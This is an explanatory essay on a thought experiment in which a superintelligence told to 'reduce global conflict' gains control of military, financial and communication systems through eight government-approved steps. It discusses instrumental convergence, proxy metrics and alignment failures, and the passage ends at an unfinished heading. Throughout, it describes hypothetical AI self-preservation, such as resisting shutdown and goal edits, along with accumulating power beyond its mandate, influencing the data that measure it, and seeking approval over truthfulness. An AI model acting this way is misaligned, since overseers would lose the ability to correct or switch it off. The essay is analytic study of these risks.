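# A superintelligence told to reduce global conflict: how a broad goal could lead to control of military, financial and communication systems

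## The scenario and the argument it makes

In a thought experiment about advanced artificial intelligence, a group of governments gives the goal "reduce global conflict" to an AI system far more capable than any person. The system pursues the goal through a series of measures, each of which saves lives, and by the end it controls the weapons, money and communications that people would need to stop it. The governments agree to every measure before it takes effect, and the system does not break into anything.

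The thought experiment belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. Less obviously, it also belongs to the study of government, because it mostly involves delegation. It starts from a goal that nearly everybody shares, while many stories about dangerous machines start from a silly goal or a hostile machine.

### The eight steps

Suppose that forty governments, after some years of worsening wars, jointly put a *superintelligence* to work, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) counts general wisdom and social skills among those tasks, so the system would excel at diplomacy as well as arithmetic. Their whole instruction to it is "reduce global conflict". Over the following years, the governments vote to give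 it more authority eight times, in this order.

1. The system forecasts wars. From harvest figures, troop movements and speeches it estimates where fighting will break out within the year, and governments can send envoys and food before the first shot.
2. It advises mediators. Human diplomats still do the talking, but they now arrive with draft terms that both sides can live with, and two civil wars end years early.
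3. It monitors ceasefires. Satellites and sensors along the line show who fired first, so a stray shell no longer restarts a war.
4. It directs aid and sanctions. Relief reaches a hungry province in days, and penalties fall on the people who pay for the fighting, where they used to fall on bystanders.
5. It limits incitement online. Platforms in the member countries follow its rulings on posts that call for killing, and massacres that begin with a rumour become rare.
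6. It runs early warning and air defence. It separates real attacks from false alarms more reliably than a tired officer can, and it intercepts the real ones.
7. It can block weapons launches. Each member accepts this veto over its own arsenal on condition that the others do too, and no leader can any longer start a nuclear war in anger or by mistake.
8. No single government can switch it off. A government planning an invasion would disable the system first, so the members give up their separate off switches, and each gains protection against the others.

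By now war kills very few people. Then some coalition members change their minds about the system. A new government wins an election on a promise to take back command of its own forces, and the system forecasts, perhaps correctly, that this would make war more likely. The coalition as a whole still has the formal power to order a shutdown. But to agree on one, its members would have to organise over networks where the system decides what counts as incitement (step 5), without relying on money it directs (step 4) or weapons it can block (step 7). The system might never use these powers against them, but they no longer have any way to make sure of that.

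### Terms

A *misaligned* system pursues goals that differ from what the people responsible for it intended. The word doesn't imply malice or consciousness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists it as a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. The difference in goals can be slight. In the scenario, the governments meant something like "fewer wars, among countries that still govern themselves", but the system pursues fewer wars whether or not countries still govern themselves.

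A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps with something else. In this scenario, reducing conflict is the final goal, and getting good satellite pictures is an instrumental one. An *open-ended goal* has no stated limit on amount, time, means or side effects, so a system can always do more to pursue it. "Reduce global conflict" is open-ended because it sets no level of violence at which the task is complete, no end date, no restrictions on methods and no protections for other things people value.

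Conflict can't be measured directly, so the system also needs a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Battle deaths per year would be an obvious choice. This proxy reflects what peace researchers call *negative peace*, the absence of violence, much better than it reflects *positive peace*, the presence of just and cooperative relations.

*Power* here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, even when others resist. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that power, resources and self-preservation help with most final goals. Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and credited the idea to earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. Self-preservation is the simplest case. A system with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value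 on its own existence.

Corrigibility and reversibility are easy to confuse. A *corrigible* system accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A grant of authority to the system is *reversible* if people can undo it. Even if the system is perfectly corrigible, the grant could be close to irreversible. The system might stop as soon as the coalition told it to, but the coalition might then discover that nobody under fifty knows how to run an air-defence network.

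A *baseline* is the state used to measure a step's effects, either the original starting point or the situation just before the step. Step 7 adds one more safeguard to a defence system that already works well if the baseline is the situation just before it, but completes the transfer of forty countries' arsenals to a machine if the baseline is the starting point.

"Control" has no agreed definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes writing on the subject for often leaving undefined what control is and what exactly people lose. It adds that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The peace scenario is simpler because the system gains whatever control the governments give up.

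### The argument in five premises

It helps to take the story apart in the way that Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treated the general worry about AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the worry out as six premises, running from "such systems will be feasible" to "the outcome will be a catastrophe", and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Together they came to roughly 5 percent by 2070, a figure that Carlsmith raised to more than 10 percent a year later. The peace scenario needs five premises:

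1. The goal is underspecified: it leaves out much of what the people who set it care about, and the gap carries over into what the system pursues.
2. Power serves the goal, so the measures that do most for it tend to be ones that give the system more authority.
3. People approve each step on its own merits.
4. People cannot undo the sum of the steps.
5. The result is not what the coalition wanted.

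Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵). This figure deserves little weight. Carlsmith warns about attaching subjective probabilities to loosely worded claims in a long argument, and the calculation covers only one route to losing control, when there may be others. The list of premises is more useful for seeing what remains of the scenario when one premise fails, and any of the five can fail while the other four hold.

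One objection to premise 1 is that a superintelligence would know that the governments did not mean to hand over the world. Bostrom made much the same point in the 2003 paper: people might not need to spell a goal out in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they really meant. The standard reply is that a system can know what somebody meant without pursuing it. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom set out in the 2012 paper, more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A system could therefore understand the governments' intention completely and still have the bare three words as its goal. But the thesis is about what is possible, not how often developers would end up with such a system. If they reliably end up with one that pursues the intention, premise 1 fails and the story stops around step 5,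 where the system tells the members that they are giving away more than they realise.

Premise 2 comes in two versions. In one, the system asks for more authority because authority is useful to it. In the other, governments offer it authority without being asked, because they see that a forecaster with a budget prevents more wars than one without. The second version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require the system to be ambitious. Either version could still be wrong when the goal is peace. People may answer a mediator more honestly if it has no power to punish them. Countries outside the coalition may arm themselves against a machine that commands forty arsenals, in which case the extra power would increase the conflict it was meant to reduce. The convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, and formal results on power support versions of it under stated assumptions,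 but neither settles what would happen with this goal in this world. Without premise 2, the system is a badly instructed adviser that the coalition has little reason to fear.

Premise 3 is about people and institutions, so its truth doesn't depend on what the machine is like. It fails if a parliament judges all eight steps together or compares step 7 with the original starting point. It also fails if governments refuse. States guard their nuclear weapons closely, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that any nuclear power would accept step 7, let alone step 8. If they all refused, the system would have considerable influence over financial and communication systems but none over nuclear weapons, which is a different and milder problem.

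Premise 4 fails if the members keep the means of going back: trained crews, separate networks, and grants that expire unless renewed. The goal may still be just as badly worded and the results just as unwelcome, but the governments will have made an ordinary policy mistake that they can correct.

Finally, somebody might accept the argument so far and not mind the outcome, since forty countries are at peace. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep power; he is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems outside human control *impose* on people. That word fits awkwardly here, because forty governments voted eight times for what happened. The philosopher Morgan Luck, whose work *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, states the dissenting view in the subtitle of a 2025 article, "why being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad".

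### Where the idea comes from

The scenario has no established single author. Pieces of it appear in fables, fiction and technical warnings, and commentators now treat the short version as common property. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), for example, describes a genie who is asked for world peace and eliminates conflict by eliminating one side. The genie story illustrates a badly worded goal and its unwanted result, but it leaves out the intermediate steps, the votes and the gradual loss of the ability to reverse course. The older sources cover those better.

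The closest precedent, and one of the oldest, is "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In 2052 four enormous computers, the Machines, direct the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. Hunger, unemployment and war have disappeared. People follow the Machines' directions voluntarily, because doing so works. Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces twenty thousand tons too much, and a canal in Mexico runs two months late. A retelling in Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as starting to glitch. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, fears at first that they are failing. He later suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the society.

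The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that nothing is wrong. Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Machines work for everyone at once, so they apply the law to humanity as a whole. Losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else, so they protect themselves first. Their "errors" are deliberate and ease their opponents out of influential jobs, one by one, with as little harm as possible. Disobeying does not help, because the Machines allow for disobedience when they calculate the next answer. Calvin admits that all this is a guess. Nobody can check it, because the Machines are the product of ten rounds of computers designing better computers, and when Byerley's staff asked one about the steel figures, it answered that the matter "admits of no explanation". Byerley calls the situation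 horrible. "Perhaps how wonderful!" says Calvin, since every conflict is now avoidable for ever. The Machines achieve this through the economy, without weapons. The story already contains nearly the whole argument, including self-preservation as a means to peace and a dispute about premise 5 that Asimov leaves open.

Ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the warning in nonfiction, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener had been looking at checkers programs that could learn to beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might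 win on points even if the country did not survive. AI researchers took up this problem with proxies decades later. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity until unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

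Wiener thought people might be unable to step in because the machine would finish before its owners understood what it was doing. The peace scenario works even if the machine is slow, because people may have years to watch what is happening and still lose the means to act.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the President hands the American nuclear arsenal to a computer, on the theory that an unemotional machine will keep the world safer than people can. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. In the novel, its designer, Charles Forbin, agrees because the request seems to fit the defence mission. When the two governments become alarmed and cut the link, both machines fire missiles until they get it back, and they soon rule the world together. Colossus announces that its purpose was to prevent war and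 that it has succeeded. Scott, writing about the film in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, sees the seizure of power as part of the assignment, because humans start wars and a machine that must guarantee peace therefore has to control them.

In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, the AI researcher David Pynadath (2007) explains why nobody can turn Colossus off. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, came out of a space programme and had a fail-safe, but Colossus came out of a military one, and its builders deliberately made it impenetrable to human interference, presumably to keep the Soviets out. Step 8 rests on the same reasoning, because any protection that keeps out an aggressor will also keep out an owner who has second thoughts. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* finds in the film the opposite verdict to Calvin's, that it is better to stay human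 and foolish, even at the risk of nuclear war, than to surrender autonomy to machines. The film makes that verdict easy to reach, because Colossus kills thousands and rules by threat. The peace scenario has no threats, and it replaces the President's single enormous grant of power with eight moderate ones.

The best-known example in the field is the paperclip maximiser, from Bostrom's 2003 paper. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the machine's highest aim becomes manufacturing paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom deliberately chose an arbitrary goal that nobody would think justified the outcome, so the example isolates the point that being very capable does not correct a bad goal. The same passage mentions a subtler failure, which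 has had far less attention. A superintelligence might bring about a "false utopia", a condition that people today would judge desirable but in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". The peace scenario is an attempt to describe this second failure in detail.

### When people want the goal

A paperclip maximiser would have the whole human race against it as soon as people saw what it was doing, so that story depends on the machine having extraordinary abilities. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence could probably defeat or persuade anyone who stood in its way, and could develop weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power. A system that people had asked to bring about peace would not need these abilities, because if it was useful, its users would give it control themselves. Much of the peace scenario would therefore work with a machine well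 short of superintelligence, provided that governments trusted it.

Some of the people who want to switch off a peacekeeping system will be planning a war, which is the entire argument for step 8. From outside, it may be hard to tell them from people who want their country's independence back. Each year of falling casualties is also a good reason to grant the system more authority, but it doesn't show whether anyone could take back the authority it was last given.

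The coalition has a reasonable case for its plan. Bostrom also argued in the 2003 paper that a superintelligence could help to remove other dangers to humanity, including war with new kinds of weapon, and he concluded that building one as soon as possible, "with great care", seemed to carry the least risk overall. Anyone who objects to the eight steps has to weigh the loss of control against the wars that would otherwise have happened. Making paperclips offers no benefit to weigh against that loss, so premise 5 is a good deal weaker here than in Bostrom's example.

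The peace scenario is not a forecast. It has no dates, and its forty governments and eight steps are round numbers chosen for convenience. *AI 2027*, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises, is a forecast, with months, a fictional company and a race with China. The peace scenario also assumes what most of the research tries to establish. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews published accounts of how people might lose control of AI. Those accounts deal with how present training methods might produce misaligned systems, and with the danger of combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one machine. The scenario supposes that such a machine exists and has its instructions. An unlikely detail in the plot therefore counts only against the premise that depends on it. If no nuclear power would ever accept step 7,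 premise 3 would be doubtful, but the claim that power serves an open-ended goal would have to be judged on other grounds.

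## What "reduce global conflict" leaves unsaid

Premise 1 is that the goal leaves out much of what the coalition cares about. Any three-word instruction does that, yet people manage with short instructions every day. Someone told to "tidy the kitchen" knows not to throw out the stove. The omissions do harm only if the things left out compete with the stated goal and whoever carries out the instruction fills the gaps differently than the people who gave it would have.

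### Five missing details

"Global conflict" might mean wars between states, civil wars, fighting between drug cartels, massacres of people who can't fight back, or all of these. "Reduce" doesn't specify by how much. One fewer death next year would literally meet the goal, and a system that stopped there would be harmless but nearly useless. The scenario assumes the more natural reading, that less conflict is always better.

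The instruction doesn't specify a time horizon either. A short war now might prevent a longer one in thirty years, so a system that adds up deaths over a century could favour a war that a system with a five-year horizon would try to stop.

Wars can end because the parties agree or because one of them wins. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026*, an annual ranking of 163 countries, the share of conflicts involving a state that ended in a peace agreement fell from 23 percent in the 1970s to about 4 percent in the 2010s, and the share that ended in a clear victory fell from 49 to 9 percent. A system could reduce conflict by reviving negotiation or by helping the stronger side win quickly. The phrase "reduce global conflict" favours neither method, and it does not specify how much money, privacy or self-government may be given up.

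The vagueness makes the goal easier to agree on. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, remarked that people use the word "peace" to obtain verbal consensus, because "it is hard to be all-out against peace". Galtung didn't think this was necessarily harmful, since a shared word can give opponents some common ground. His remark may explain why the coalition's instruction is only three words long. Forty governments could sign it, but they might never have signed a version that settled which wars count and what each member would give up to end them.

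### Two kinds of peace

Galtung wanted to keep the ordinary idea that peace is the absence of violence, but he broadened what counts as violence. He rejected the narrow definition, bodily harm that somebody inflicts on purpose, because "highly unacceptable social orders would still be compatible with peace". He proposed that violence is whatever keeps people's actual physical and mental condition below what it could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but the same death today is violence when medicine could have prevented it.

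Galtung used "personal" or "direct" violence for harm done by a particular person, and "structural" violence for harm that comes from the way a society is arranged. A husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, while a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance is structural violence. George Washington University's *Negative and Positive Peace Framework* summarises negative peace as the absence of direct violence and positive peace as the absence of structural violence. It adds that Galtung popularised this pair of terms but did not invent it, since Martin Luther King had already used it in the "Letter from Birmingham Jail".

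The world after step 8 could be quite violent under Galtung's wide definition of violence, which includes imprisonment, indoctrination and threats. It even includes a display of weapons that never hurts anybody, because the display constrains what people do. An authority that can stop any army and rule on any public statement might constrain people a great deal without using weapons.

Asking for positive peace instead could well have led the coalition to a worse result. Structural violence includes unequal incomes, schooling and medical care, and a system ordered to remove all of it would have a reason to reorganise every economy on Earth. It would also need a view of what each person's life could be, an idea that Galtung admitted is "highly problematic" for mental life in particular. The wider goal does have one advantage. Galtung's list of structural wrongs gives special weight to unequal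 power over how resources are distributed, so a system that took the list seriously would have to count its own authority as part of the problem, which would give it a reason for restraint that a system pursuing negative peace lacks.

### What the statistics count

A system told to reduce conflict needs a way to measure it, and the obvious source is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, whose definitions most researchers use. Its staff record an armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them a government, fight over government or territory and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. If at least 1,000 die in battle that year, they classify it as a war. The programme has separate categories for fighting between groups that aren't governments and for the deliberate killing of civilians, each also with a threshold of 25 deaths.

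For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) gives a total of about 244,600 deaths from organised violence, the second-highest figure since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. It lists 65 conflicts that involved a state, the most since the records begin in 1946, and 13 of these were wars. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, puts the battle deaths in the 65 conflicts at about 153,000, which gives this breakdown:

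| Category | What it covers | Deaths in 2025 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict | Fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side | 153,000 |
| One-sided violence | Deliberate killing of civilians by a state or an organised group | 76,500 |
| Non-state conflict | Fighting between organised groups, none of them a state | 14,500 |

The choice of proxy makes a large difference. In 2025 a paramilitary alliance captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher and, by many reports, massacred civilians there. Those killings are the main reason deaths from one-sided violence rose more than fivefold in a year. A system that used battle deaths as its proxy would have no reason to prevent such killings. It would also ignore the 75 non-state conflicts that the German broadcaster DW mentions for the same year, such as the wars between Mexican cartels.

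In an example from UCDP's guide, two rebel groups each fight the government, and 20 people die in each struggle. Neither struggle reaches the threshold, so UCDP would record no conflict, even though 40 people died. It would record one if a single group's fighting had killed 25. A system that minimised the *number* of conflicts could therefore make progress by splitting rebel movements into smaller ones.

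Extrajudicial killings inside government facilities don't count as one-sided violence. This rule is reasonable for scholars who want to separate war from repression. It would be dangerous as part of a target, because a regime that moved its killing from the streets into prisons would appear more peaceful.

The *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) describes two further limits. Battle deaths exclude people who die of hunger and disease caused by war. The estimates are also deliberately cautious. When sources disagree and none is clearly better, the coders normally use the lower figure, and they revise the totals every year as information comes in. These revisions can be large. UCDP first put the total for 2024 at almost 160,000, but a year later OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gave it as 187,000. If a government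 judged the system by this year's fall in deaths, next year's revision might be larger than that fall.

The Global Peace Index is broader. It combines 23 indicators, from deaths in internal conflict to homicides, weapons exports and how safe people feel walking home at night. The Institute for Economics & Peace says the index measures negative peace. The indicators cover some repression, through the share of people in jail and a scale of political terror, but none covers elections or press freedom. In the 2026 scores for ongoing conflict, Turkmenistan, a dictatorship with no independent press, rates as slightly more peaceful than Canada (1.421 against 1.465, where lower is better). Canada does much better on the safety and security scores, so the full index reflects differences between the two countries that a system optimising only the conflict scores would miss.

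Some of the other indicators would become misleading in a world with a superintelligence. More police officers and soldiers per head worsen a country's score, because people have usually done the policing and fighting. If software replaced them, the score would improve, however closely the software watched everybody. The average number of soldiers has already fallen from 638 to 518 per 100,000 people since 2008, which the institute attributes to the technology of war. A large language model produces one of the most heavily weighted indicators, the intensity of internal conflict, by searching the web and placing each country on a scale. UCDP's coders work largely from news reports and social media. After step 5, the system in the scenario would be ruling on some of the material people use to calculate its own results.

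### Three policies and a missing number

Better data wouldn't settle which policy the system should choose. Suppose the system can predict exactly the results of three policies: continuing to support human mediators, setting up a single armed authority over all countries, or putting the whole population under total surveillance. The figures below are invented, and freedom is scored from 0 to 100.

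| Policy | Deaths per year | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 70,000 | 100 |
| Single armed authority | 10,000 | 40 |
| Total surveillance | 1,000 | 5 |

A system that minimises deaths picks surveillance. Most people would hesitate, because they care about the right-hand column too. One way to express this is to charge each policy *w* deaths for every point of freedom lost:

cost = deaths + *w* × (100 − freedom)

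Mediation's total is then 70,000 whatever *w* is, the armed authority's is 10,000 + 60*w*, and surveillance's is 1,000 + 95*w*. Surveillance has a lower total than the armed authority when 35*w* is less than 9,000, or *w* is below about 257. The armed authority has a lower total than mediation when 60*w* is less than 60,000, or *w* is below 1,000. Someone who puts *w* at 100 should choose surveillance, someone who puts it at 500 should choose the armed authority, and someone who puts it at 1,500 should stay with the mediators. These three people should choose differently even though they all want to reduce global conflict and agree on every fact in the table.

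The instruction contains no *w*. Leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to zero, at least for a system whose only aim is to minimise deaths. The coalition never voted for zero, and probably none of its members would have.

Nobody can measure freedom to the nearest point, and deaths and freedom aren't independent, since unfree governments kill people too. Some philosophers would also refuse to say how many lives would justify a given loss of freedom, because they think certain rights must not be violated to save any number of lives. The phrase "reduce global conflict" doesn't convey that refusal either. Anyone who builds a composite measure, though, has to choose weights. An expert panel sets the weights for the Global Peace Index, and it gave a country's internal peace 60 percent of the total after what the institute that publishes the index calls a "robust debate". By the institute's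 own test, about 70 percent of comparisons between two countries come out the same under any weighting of the index's three main domains, while in the other 30 percent the weights determine which country ranks as more peaceful.

### What happens to everything else

The example has only three policies, and the one that is worst for freedom happens to score best on the proxy. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when this must happen. In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising the world's score on that objective for as long as it can.

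They first prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute and score higher, so it would not have settled. If the objective leaves out freedom, the machine would reduce it even without disliking it, because it could use the resources that freedom takes up.

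That result alone doesn't make the outcome bad, because the gains might be worth the losses. The main theorem adds a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to what must be given up for it. Under this condition, if some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, optimising the incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off than any chosen level.

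One example of the model is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two into the objective. Total value first rises, then levels off and falls below where it began, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. The eight steps could follow a similar curve. Forecasts and mediation save many lives and take almost nothing from anyone, while the later grants save fewer lives and take more. In the three-policy example, moving from mediation to an armed authority saves 1,000 lives for each point of freedom lost, and then moving to surveillance saves only 257.

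How much of this carries over to the peace scenario depends on three assumptions: the machine never stops optimising, nobody changes its objective along the way, and the attributes compete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly revising the objective can prevent the loss, provided that the machine doesn't interfere. Peace and freedom may also partly support each other. For instance, a free press can expose preparations for war, so a system that minimised deaths would protect the press, but only as much of it as helped to prevent wars. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS also raised a concern about how far the results apply to real settings, according to the conference's summary of its reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

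The philosopher Neth makes a more precise criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The main theorem depends on the floors being low enough, and sometimes they aren't. In one of Neth's examples, a person values happiness and beauty equally and a machine maximises happiness alone. If the world starts with 2 units of each, the machine ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than the 4 units at the start. If the world starts with 3 of each, the same end point is clearly worse than the 6 units at the start. Neth also points out that compactness excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and many sensible views include such a limit.

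Neth proposes a simpler condition. If some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every possible world where it is at its floor is worse than today's, then complete optimisation of the proxy must end in a world worse than the present one. This avoids the technical trouble, but it also shows how much the conclusion depends on a value judgement. In the scenario, the condition is that no amount of peace would make up for having no freedom at all. Somebody who values a point of freedom at fewer than about 726 deaths prefers total surveillance to mediation in the example above, and might well reject the condition. For that person, the coalition's omission has done no harm, or none that can be shown mathematically.

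The theorems are also about the long run and don't establish how fast the decline comes. An incomplete goal could do good for decades before doing any damage, which would make the damage harder to foresee.

### Why the task is never finished

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where a machine does what people asked in a way they neither foresaw nor wanted. In the book's example, people ask an AI to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles. An AI asked for peace might similarly reduce war by forbidding everyone to cross borders or hold meetings. The term can wrongly suggest that the machine twists requests out of spite. As one commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, observed, the machine pursues the goal directly and disregards whatever the goal doesn't mention.

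A modest target may not solve the problem. Bostrom argued that even an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips may never stop, because it can't be completely certain that it has made ten, and checking again always does slightly more for the goal than doing nothing. The economist Gans (2018) works through a version with a million paperclips in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can never be certain that it hasn't miscounted. So it makes some extra paperclips to be safe or, if it has to make *exactly* a million, keeps building computing machinery to check the count.

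This sounds contrived with paperclips, because the remaining doubt is tiny and any small penalty on further effort would outweigh it. But ten paperclips stay made, while a year without war does not guarantee another, so the doubt about peace is large and reasonable. A general somewhere may be planning a coup, and the system could become a little surer that no one is by adding another sensor or another rule about who may meet whom. Even if the coalition had written "fewer than 10,000 deaths a year" into the goal, the system could always do something to make next year's success more likely.

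This argument applies to a *maximiser*, a system that always takes whichever action does most for its goal. Several commenters on the same summary objected that nobody is likely to build one. People settle for an option that is good enough and move on, and they balance many aims at once. A sensibly designed machine might do the same, in which case it would never start checking endlessly. But the people in the scenario may themselves add some pressure to maximise, because when a war does break out, the member governments will ask why the system didn't do more to prevent it.

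### A bad goal and a goal that doesn't take

Suppose the coalition gets the wording right, in nine hundred pages that settle which conflicts count, rule out various methods and set *w* at 1,200. The developers still have to produce a system that pursues the goal those pages describe. They would probably do it by training, which means rewarding behaviour that looks right and adjusting the system to produce more of it. If following the system's advice led to peace in every training exercise, the developers might end up with a system that values having its advice followed. During training, nobody could tell it apart from a system that pursues the intended goal. Better drafting can help with a badly stated goal, which researchers often call a failure of *outer alignment*, but not with a failure to instil a well-stated one, which they often call a failure of *inner alignment*.

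The line between means and ends can blur because people have to turn the goal into rewards, and they may misstate it when they do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses the common practice of giving some credit for useful intermediate results. In its main example, a machine earns a large reward for reaching the final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers attach even a twentieth of that reward to an intermediate goal, the machine earns the highest average reward by staying at the intermediate goal for ever. The example is artificial and depends on the final reward being both large and slow to recur, but ending wars is rather similar. A settlement may take ten years, while a system can provide satellite coverage of a ceasefire line every day. Developers who gave a little credit for coverage because it helps could get a system that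 aimed at monitoring and not particularly at peace.

People disagree about how often training would go wrong in this way. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. If so, the coalition's choice of words hardly matters, because the system would very likely pursue something else anyway.

### Whether it would know what the coalition meant

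According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could know that the forty governments did not mean total surveillance and still not care. This is the standard reply to the objection that it would understand what they meant. Similarly, a tax lawyer may understand the purpose of a law better than anyone in parliament and still look for a loophole.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that the literal sentence became the system's goal while everything around it remained mere information. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* doubted that this could happen. Suppose the instruction is to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. A machine that can't understand "going on as usual" is no more likely to understand "make ten paperclips". If its builders know how to make it pursue one, they should know how to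 make it pursue the other.

Current language models make this point stronger than it was when Bostrom wrote. Developers train them on a vast amount of human writing and then on people's judgements of their answers, rather than programming a sentence into them as a goal. People mark down an answer that follows the wording of a request but misses the point. A model asked to "cut the waffle" from a letter removes the padding. Given the coalition's three words, such a model would probably respond with questions, or with proposals that assumed countries would stay independent. If similar training produced a superintelligence, and still worked at that level, the literal-minded machine of the older thought experiments would be the wrong thing to worry about.

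That leaves two difficulties. One is that human judgements reward whatever people approve of, and Brookings raises the possibility that a system learns to win approval rather than to be truthful or helpful. A letter that wins approval is usually truthful and helpful too, because the person who asked for it can read the result. But when a peace policy takes thirty years to play out, the people judging it see falling casualty figures and little other evidence. They approved all eight steps in the scenario, so a system that had learned to seek approval would have had no reason to stop at any of them.

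The other difficulty would remain even if training worked perfectly. A system can act on what the coalition meant only if the coalition meant something definite, and on the points that matter most it may not have. The members signed three words partly to avoid arguing about the rest. A system that really cared about their intention would have to go back and ask them for *w*. Suppose half the members answer 200 and the other half 1,500. Surveillance ranks first at 200, and mediation ranks first at 1,500. At the average, 850, the armed authority ranks first, though neither group put it first. Both groups rank it second, so it may be a decent compromise, but the coalition also never decided whether to settle the matter by averaging.

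## Why gaining power serves the goal

Whatever value of *w* the coalition chooses, its system has to achieve its goal in a world where other people can refuse, interfere or switch it off. Premise 2 is that power serves the goal. Most published arguments for this premise concern goals in general, and critics have found weaknesses in them. The argument that power serves the goal of peace needs less mathematics and withstands most of the criticism.

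### The same means for different goals

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while switched off and would win more of them with more computing power. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's description of such drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

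Bostrom's 2012 list has five items: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Power isn't on the list by name, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many or all such items are forms of it. An agent has at least some power until it is destroyed, and money, information and intelligence all let it do more.

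All five would help a system that aims at peace. It can't mediate next year's crisis if someone has switched it off, and it forecasts better with more satellites. If one coalition member secretly changed the system's goal to "win our border dispute", the system would prevent fewer wars, so it has a reason to protect its goal from editing, even when the whole coalition wants the edit. Philosophers dispute this last item. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

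The thesis does not depend on machines having desires. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which aimed at checkmate only in the sense that it calculated which moves fitted into a plan that led there. A system can aim at fewer wars in the same sense, and staying in operation fits into nearly every plan for achieving that.

### The power-seeking theorem

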